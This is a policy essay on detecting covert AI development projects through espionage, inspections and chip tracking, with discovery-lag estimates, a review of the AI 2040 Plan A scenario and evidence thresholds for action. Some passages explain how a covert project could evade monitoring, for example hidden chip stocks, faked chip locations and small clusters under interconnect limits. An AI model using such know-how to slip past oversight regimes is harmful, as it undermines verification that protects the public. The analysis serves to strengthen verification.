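The choice of dates makes a moderate difference to the forecast. A mean lag of 6.5 years gives a 14 percent chance of discovery in the first year, compared with 7 percent for a mean lag of 13 years.

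### What four cases cannot show

Programs that nobody found are a bigger problem. If the discovery rate is constant, the best estimate of L is the total years all the programs stayed hidden, divided by the number of discoveries. One more program that ran undiscovered for ten years would add ten years to the total without adding a discovery, raising L from about nine years to eleven. Four or five such programs would raise it to about twenty.

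Leaving out quick discoveries biases the estimate the other way. The CIA judged within about three years of the Soviet bomb program's start that the program existed, and the United States found Dimona a little over five years after Israel committed to it. Adding these two cases would lower L to about seven.

Four cases are also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and the rate were constant, the 95 percent confidence interval for L would run from about 4 to 32 years. The chance of finding a project in its first year could then be from 3 to 22 percent.

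The rate of discovery probably isn't constant either. If it were, and L were nine years, agencies should have found at least one of the four programs within five years, since the chance of all four staying hidden that long is only about one in ten. Four cases are too few to settle this, but it makes sense that a program is hardest to find at the start, before it has put up large buildings or placed many orders, and before any of its staff have become disillusioned. The formula therefore probably overstates the chance of finding a project in its first year or two, and an AI project may not need longer than that.

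### A race between hiding and finding

Technology can also change the rate of discovery. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates a competition between tools that help a state build a bomb secretly and tools that help outsiders detect it. The hiding tools, which include 3D printing and AI models that replace scarce experts, start with a score of 20 and rise smoothly toward a ceiling of 120 because companies keep improving them for commercial reasons. Detection tools, such as satellites and software that analyzes trade records, start at 50. They improve only in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments tend to upgrade monitoring after a crisis.

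The gap between the two scores determines the chance that outsiders detect an attempt. If g is the hiding score minus the detection score, that chance is:

p = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4g))

Outsiders detect 55 percent of attempts when the scores are equal, and never less than 10 percent, no matter how much higher the hiding score is. Allison and Herzog assume that one state makes a covert attempt every 20 years on average. They calculate R, the expected number of attempts that would escape detection over ten years, and then the chance of at least one as 1 − exp(−R). This looks like the lag formula but measures the opposite outcome, since a higher figure means that more programs stay hidden.

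The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. "Large upgrades" means that governments make three bigger improvements to detection, in the first, third and sixth years, and get better at combining evidence from different sensors. In the last two columns, more states try to build a bomb once hiding tools are far ahead of detection.

| Hiding tools double every | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
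|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Large upgrades nearly eliminate the risk if hiding tools improve slowly but barely reduce it when they improve very fast, unless more states are tempted to try. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog think governments would gain more by restricting the hiding tools or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

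The paper presents the model as a way to compare policies rather than a prediction, and the model's starting point is too optimistic. When hiding starts 30 points behind detection, the formula implies that outsiders detect more than 99.99 percent of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with detection lags of five to fifteen years. As a result, almost all the risk in the slowest case builds up after about the sixth year, when hiding overtakes detection.

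Like the lag calculation, Allison and Herzog's check on the attempt rate misses any programs that outsiders never uncovered. They count four covert nuclear efforts that outsiders uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and then exclude Iraq and North Korea because those programs began before 1991.

The idea of a changing detection rate is still useful for AI. The computing power needed for a given capability falls every year, so a project that needs a large data center at first might later fit in an ordinary building. If agencies start with the one-in-nine annual rate and it halves every two years, they would find 23 percent of projects within five years, compared with 43 percent if the rate stayed constant.

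### Adjusting the rate for AI

An AI agreement would give agencies some advantages they lacked in the four cases. Governments would declare their chips, and monitors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' records. Nobody had a comparable list of fermentation tanks in the Soviet Union. But the chip count would be incomplete from the start. According to Epoch AI, the chips diverted or missing in known cases alone have roughly a quarter as much computing power as the chips China bought legally or made itself.

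Agencies would also be looking for violations from the first day, which they weren't doing after the 1972 biological weapons treaty. Their greater alertness should shorten the lag but also cause more false alarms.

Better collection tools bring problems as well as benefits. *Espionage in Our AI Future* argues that AI makes good technical collection cheaper but will also "supercharge disinformation and fabrication", so agencies will need human sources even more to check what they collect. War on the Rocks adds that software better at detecting violations is also better at inferring a country's other secrets. Governments may therefore allow less monitoring as the tools improve.

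The number of people who understand a project's purpose probably matters most, because inside evidence helped expose all four programs. Suppose insiders account for 60 percent of the annual discovery rate and automation cuts the number of people who know from 1,000 to 50. If each person is as likely to talk as before, the insiders' part of the rate falls by 95 percent, and the lag L rises from nine to about 21 years. A small data center with no distinctive cooling equipment and the difficulty of telling an agent from a tool system would both lengthen the lag further. Shorter projects would not change L, but agencies would have less time to find them.

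The table shows the chance of discovery for three values of L. A three-year lag would require agencies to find projects three times as fast as in the past.

| Length of project | L = 3 years | L = 9 years | L = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 year | 28% | 11% | 5% |
| 2 years | 49% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 years | 81% | 43% | 22% |
| 10 years | 96% | 67% | 39% |

An average of three years to discovery seems plausible for an undeclared data center with tens of thousands of chips in a country that foreign agencies already watch closely. The agencies would have about an even chance of identifying it within two years. An average of twenty years seems more realistic for a project that uses a few thousand chips inside a legal AI company, with a few dozen people who know what the work is for. Agencies would have roughly a 5 percent chance of discovering that project in its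 first year. Both averages are estimates based on judgement, and the one-year figures could easily be too high if discovery is least likely at the start.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, instead estimates how many AI chips a government could hide and how quickly a project could advance with them. It recommends an agreement called Plan A, under which the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Plan A does not ban agents, so the covert project that the scenario considers is an attempt to reach superintelligence first.

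The modelling starts with an estimate of how many chips China could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that both governments act competently. They are the main estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quoted in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research.

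In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes a slightly worse case in which governments trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and China hides the other 1.5 percent. Alexander reports that a secret project using the hidden chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The range may be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten guessed that a thorough effort would leave about a million (5 percent) of today's 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. But no single government would hold all of those, and today's missing chips will become a smaller share of the total as production grows. The AI Futures Project expects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the start of 2029.

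Even a small share would be a lot of computing power. The median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is about 500 times what a 100-day training run of 10^25 operations would need. The AI Futures Project still expects slow progress, because a project trying to reach superintelligence first must also run huge numbers of experiments. It estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems, six times slower (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8 times).

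A slower project also gives agencies more time to find it. With L at nine years, the chance of discovering a one-year project is 11 percent. If less computing power stretches the same work to six years, the chance rises to 49 percent, with a range of 32 to 59 percent across the interval for the slowdown. Limits on chips could therefore help intelligence agencies find a project even if nobody ever finds its hidden chips. The benefit would be much smaller for a project that only had to add agent training to a model it already had.

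In the scenario, a covert project has a less than 10 percent chance of winning, according to a passage that another reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog. To win, the project must stay hidden and advance fast enough. If L is nine years, a ten-year project has a 33 percent chance of staying hidden. The scenario's estimate then holds only if a hidden project has less than about a 30 percent chance of advancing fast enough. If L is twenty years, that limit falls to about 16 percent.

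The estimate does not mean that agencies would find 90 percent of covert projects, because some would fail without being found. A covert agent project could also achieve its own goals long before anyone built superintelligence.

The figures may have changed since July. Timewell (2026) found corrections and updates to the supplements as late as 23 September. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team had "different intuitions" about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

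### Objections and replies

One reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one, especially since Plan A makes companies publish their research. An author replied that the covert project in that part of the scenario has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research has about 100 million. Plan A also lets legal projects advance mainly by adding chips rather than by finding better algorithms, and a covert project can copy the algorithms but not the added chips.

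This reply is convincing if the covert project must catch up with legal ones. Under a rule against agents, the covert project would have a much easier task, because it would only have to build a banned agent.

Other readers doubted that hardware would remain the main obstacle. One pointed out that, by a common estimate, an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain, so 1.5 million of them might be plenty for a project with the right algorithm. An author answered that this is a reason to limit algorithms while allowing more chips, and that 1.5 million is the figure before any chance of detection. The reader then asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the banned algorithms.

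The AI Futures Project lists how limiting large experiments would affect algorithmic progress as a question for further research. In a podcast interview quoted by a commenter, one of the scenario's authors also accepted that publishing research would not slow algorithmic progress enough without regulation.

A reader who would rather dismantle the chip industry was more optimistic about espionage, and put the chance that it would expose a covert project at over 70 percent. With L at nine years, the lag formula reaches 70 percent after about 11 years. The same reader thought most chips fail after about five years. That would badly hurt a decade-long project that could not replace them, but would make little difference to one that needed them for 100 days.

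One author replied that destroying the world's chip factories could make a small covert project more dangerous. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage if everybody else has far more, but it could be decisive if nobody else has any. The author did not think it was obvious which plan would work better.

The reader who quoted the 10 percent figure objected that a covert project can be worthwhile without winning. China would gain from any agreement that slowed the United States, so it might sign one and keep a secret project going as a bonus. This is a good reason not to use the chance of winning as an estimate of how many governments would cheat. China could still lose the agreement if the project were exposed, so its decision would depend partly on how likely it thought it was to be caught.

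The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* led to a dispute about what would count as discovery. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy much of the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

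The lags behind every percentage in the lag table end when an agency knew what a program was. Getting a government to admit to the program can take much longer. Britain and the United States needed more than two years after Pasechnik's defection to get Moscow to admit to Biopreparat, and an AI project could be finished before a similar dispute was settled.

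## Deciding how far an AI agreement can rely on intelligence

If foreign intelligence agencies have only about a one-in-nine chance of identifying a covert AI agent project in its first year, an agreement that depends on them alone will miss most short projects. Negotiators could accept this weakness and let each government act on what its own agencies find. They could also have the agencies pass leads to international inspectors, or ban something easier to detect than an AI agent, such as a large stock of chips. An agreement can combine these approaches, but what the agencies have to find out depends on which one it relies on most.

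### National intelligence and the threat of sabotage

The best-known plan that relies mainly on spies does not need a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, so each would sabotage any project that got too close. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. A government would begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, bomb data centers.

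This plan is attractive because a government has to convince only itself. It doesn't need to negotiate a definition of the banned work or show its sources to an international body. Israel, for example, destroyed al-Kibar without waiting for inspectors or American agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider the spying relatively easy. They write that one undisclosed software flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

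AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that rivals could see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it, and each side would have to watch many laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, since a government that discovers a foreign spy in a laboratory cannot tell whether they came to monitor the work or steal it.

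As evidence, AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. But an official's surprise doesn't prove that intelligence agencies missed something. A White House adviser was surprised by Libya's nuclear program in 2003 even though the agencies had followed it for three years.

The general objection is still a good one. To time an attack, a government must know how large and how advanced a project is, which is what agencies most often got wrong about weapons programs. Mistakes would also be more dangerous than in ordinary intelligence work. If a government attacked every time it saw a sign that raised the chance of a covert project to 24 percent, as in the earlier example, about three in four of its attacks would be mistakes.

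Sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that large projects could use their own AI systems to fix software flaws until cyberattacks no longer worked. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles, which would make it dangerously unstable.

Some researchers would rather limit the damage from a missed program. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack on weak evidence.

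Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to depend on espionage alone either. They hope the threat of sabotage will give governments the leverage to demand inspections. Their plan also works better for huge, well-known projects than for a few thousand chips hidden inside a legal company, where a saboteur would have no target until somebody found the project.

### Sending inspectors where intelligence points

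The IAEA's failure to find Iraq's covert program before 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's inspection agreement. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, the IAEA's staff worked on the reforms for four years before a committee agreed on a model text. The IAEA's board approved the text in 1997.

The protocol gives inspectors more information about every part of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and access to more places. The IAEA says this gives it much greater assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. But each country has to conclude its own protocol, and many were slow to do so. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, an undated paper from Australia's foreign ministry, counted 129 countries that had signed but only 89 protocols in force. Without a protocol, the IAEA has limited ability to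 detect undeclared work, according to the paper.

An AI version could cover chip factories, importers and data centers of every size, and let inspectors visit buildings that a government had not declared, but inspectors would still need to know which buildings to visit. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first hint of secret work, while international inspectors can enter the site and confirm or disprove the allegation, because other governments see them as legitimate.

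Combining intelligence with inspections has a better record than either method alone. It exposed Iraq's uranium separators in 1991 and later helped uncover Iran's first two undeclared sites. Sharing intelligence with inspectors can also expose bad intelligence, as it did when the IAEA received the Niger documents and found they were forged.

Acton considers sharing intelligence with inspectors critical to verification but acknowledges risks for both sides. An intelligence agency might expose a spy by sharing, and inspectors who act on its tips might look like its agents. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of known nuclear proliferation cases, found that countries shared more once the IAEA became better at protecting their intelligence.

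Better protection of intelligence sources makes it harder for the accused country to defend itself. An assessment quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* describes governments handing documents to a senior IAEA official or an aide, or giving a closed briefing at an embassy. The agency had no transparent way to authenticate the material and no established procedure for showing it to the accused country. An AI inspectorate could have a small panel from several countries examine the original evidence, then tell the accused government which site, dates and activity were in question without naming the source.

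The nuclear precedent applies better to small countries than to large ones. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter post with James McKeon, points out that AI researchers often confuse the IAEA's checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian with arms control treaties, which let rival powers check on each other. The IAEA's Additional Protocol was mainly a way to get broader declarations from countries without nuclear weapons. It is a reasonable model for finding a covert agent project in a smaller country, but the United States and China would have to negotiate access to each other's laboratories as equals.

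### Limits on chips instead of agents

Negotiators can also avoid some difficult detection problems by changing what the ban covers. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have required inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

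A limit on chips would similarly restrict something outsiders can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of hoping to find secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, and even a project that split its training among many small sites would need the chips.

Inspectors could start by counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to make sure none left. Chips made later could report their location, which monitors would check by timing the chips' replies to servers around the world. This would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it to fake a location. Operators would also keep records of what the chips did. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded work in a data center that both sides trusted, then check that too little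 unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart also favor slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an outside connection too slow to join a larger training run. It could still answer users' questions, because sending text uses little data.

That method would be much less effective against agents. At the rate assumed earlier, 128 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 100 days with no outside connection. This is far too little for a large training run, but it might be enough to train an existing model to act as an agent. An operator could also run the finished agent over a slow connection, since many of its instructions and actions would be text.

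The main advantage of a chip limit is that agencies would not have to prove a project's purpose, just as they would not for the undeclared data center described earlier. Daley considers monitoring training compute defensible for now, because a large training run leaves evidence before the model is ready. But models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer.

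Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, provided they had the political will and allowed enough access. Most of the technical methods still need years of development. A chip limit would burden people who want the chips for harmless work.

The best arrangement for a ban on agents is probably a chip limit enforced by inspectors. Intelligence agencies would give the inspectors leads but would not decide whether anyone had cheated. Like the 1963 treaty, this arrangement would leave a gap in the activity that is hardest to detect. A company could secretly train an agent on its permitted chips without breaking the limit, so monitors would still need its logs or an insider to find out.

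### How verification can undermine itself

Inspections can make an agreement harder to accept. Records that show whether a laboratory kept to a training limit may also show how fast it experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

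Daley wants inspections to reveal only whether a country is complying, and wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. An AI system might be able to do this. The August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes AI inspectors that would examine sensitive code, report only whether it broke the rules and then wipe their memory. But the technology is immature, and IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technical AI verification. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting model.

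The loop is a serious problem, but countries can escape it. As Panda notes, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted extremely intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of their missiles, even though both had military secrets to protect. That was an easier case than AI because the inspected sites did not also run a large part of the civilian economy.

Panda and McKeon also warn against worst-case thinking, which becomes harder to avoid as the possible damage grows. Daley gives an example from the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters emphasized how difficult it would be. Science alone could not determine how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

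Low detection rates for past weapons programs can be misused in the same way. An agreement may be worth having even if agencies would miss many small violations, as long as they would catch the dangerously large ones in time to respond. In Daley's modest example, the United States and China could continue large training runs but would declare them in advance and let inspectors monitor them. Even this would work only if both governments valued advance warning more than a chance to surprise the other.

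### Rules for handling the evidence

Under any of these arrangements, analysts will have to judge incomplete evidence. The weapons cases suggest working rules for doing so, though some are better supported than others.

The check with the best record is whether a source could have known what they reported. It worked for the photographs of al-Kibar and for spies' reports on Khan's network. It also exposed Curveball, but only after the invasion of Iraq.

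These checks will become more important as lying gets easier. Mulligan (2026) warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that an informant could give an AI model colleagues' names and details of their work and get back a stream of plausible false reports. The same tools can produce supporting photographs and documents, which used to be difficult to fake without an intelligence agency's help.

AI might also help detect lies. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory but expects it to do worse in the field. Scher suggests using lie detection as extra screening for researchers and officials. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people screened are hiding a project. A test that is right 98 percent of the time would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 20 innocent people. At 80 percent accuracy, it would flag 8 of the 10 and 198 innocent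 people. Because most of the people flagged would be innocent, a flag would justify another interview but not an accusation.

Some evidence also suggests that writing down rival explanations helps. Analysts considered whether the Syrian reactor could be for electricity or research before they concluded that it was for weapons. On Iraq, the agencies never wrote a paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, and this clearly did harm. The Syrian case alone does not show that the exercise makes analysts more accurate, since they can list an alternative only to dismiss it. For a suspected covert agent project, the list should at least include a permitted tool system, an authorized safety test and secret but legal military work.

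The evidence for rating confidence in each claim separately is mixed. At al-Kibar, inspectors later supported the high-confidence judgement that the building was a reactor, while the low-confidence claim about weapons is still formally open. The 2002 estimate on Iraq also rated its claims separately, but some of its high-confidence claims were badly wrong. Separate ratings can show readers which claim is weakest, but their accuracy depends on how well the analysts understand their evidence.

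Keeping dissents visible has the least evidence that it works. The phrase "most agencies" in the 2002 estimate obscured how much of the nuclear case against Iraq depended on the disputed tubes. But the estimate also recorded the State Department's dissent, and this did not stop the war. A dissent would probably be more useful if it appeared beside the claim it disputes, along with the fact that could settle the argument. For the tubes, that fact was the size of Iraq's existing rocket.

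### When to inspect and when to accuse

Governments should also decide in advance what evidence justifies an inspection and what justifies an accusation. Nobody tried this in the weapons cases, so they don't show whether it works. The lack of such standards did harm in early 2003, when American agencies barely changed their view after hundreds of inspections in Iraq found no chemical or biological stocks. AI Frontiers calls for clear thresholds for action, and Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

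An inspection requires less evidence than an accusation because a mistake costs less. Suppose that acting against a real project brings a benefit B, acting against an innocent country has a cost C, and the probability of a project is p. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this formula to three responses. The costs are only illustrations.

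| Response | Cost of a mistake, relative to the benefit of being right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | One-tenth | 9% |
| Public accusation | 3 times | 75% |
| Sabotage | 20 times | 95% |

By these figures, the 24 percent chance of a covert project at the unexplained compound discussed earlier would justify an inspection but not an accusation. Genuine training records that raised the chance to 94 percent would justify accusing the government, but would fall just short of justifying sabotage.

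Rival governments would never agree on the probability that a secret project exists, so an agreement would have to specify which types of evidence justify an inspection or an accusation. A gap in the chip count might be enough for an inspection, as might a report from an insider whose access analysts had checked. An accusation could require two independent sources, at least one of them providing evidence that a permitted laboratory would rarely produce. If a government refused an inspection when the evidence met the standard, the refusal should count as a breach. Other governments would then not have to guess why it was being secretive, as they did with Iraq.

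One drawback of fixed standards is that a cheater can learn from them how much evidence is safe to leave behind. Daley suggests testing detection methods jointly before negotiating positions are set, and publishing the conclusions and uncertainty while keeping sensitive methods secret. Scientists set a precedent when they developed and tested the monitoring system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but that work took two decades.

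Speed also matters after a detection. Daley points out that if monitors discover a banned training run after the operator has copied the model, the discovery gives governments information but comes too late to serve as a warning. The agreement would therefore need fast inspections and penalties that governments could apply in stages, starting with closer monitoring or the loss of market access.

### The agencies' readiness in 2026

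Outsiders cannot see most of what American intelligence agencies know about foreign AI projects, but published advice suggests that the agencies still have a lot of work to do. IFP recommends that they put their China technology specialists in one organization, share raw intelligence among them and hire private AI experts to help interpret it. The agencies' targets would include laboratory executives, regulators and chip companies.

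IFP also wants the agencies to learn where rivals keep large quantities of computing power and how they use it, without depending on the rivals' cooperation. It compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA. IFP expects that if governments made a deal before better verification technology was ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the work of certifying compliance. These recommendations imply intelligence gaps but don't show how large they are.

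At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, former officials focused on keeping foreign spies out of American laboratories. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the counterintelligence effort had "lagged way behind" because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). This weakness would also make covert projects harder to find, because a project that started with a stolen American model could skip the large training run that monitors have the best chance of noticing.

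Mulligan, a former CIA officer writing in the agency's journal, doubts that CIA officers abroad would recognize important AI information if they came across it. He proposes basic AI training for all of them, whatever their specialty, with experts at headquarters handling technical questions.

Mulligan gives another reason, besides the need to check false material, why AI will make human sources more valuable. As technical collection gets cheaper, more countries will have it, and a well-placed spy will give a country an advantage that the others lack.

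But recruiting these sources will be harder, because cameras and small drones can follow a suspected intelligence officer and software can search months of recordings for a meeting. Mulligan sees an opportunity in many AI researchers' doubts about their work. Some who would ignore an appeal to national rivalry might respond to one about preventing a catastrophe. An agency would do best to approach them before a secret project hires them, while they can still travel and talk freely.
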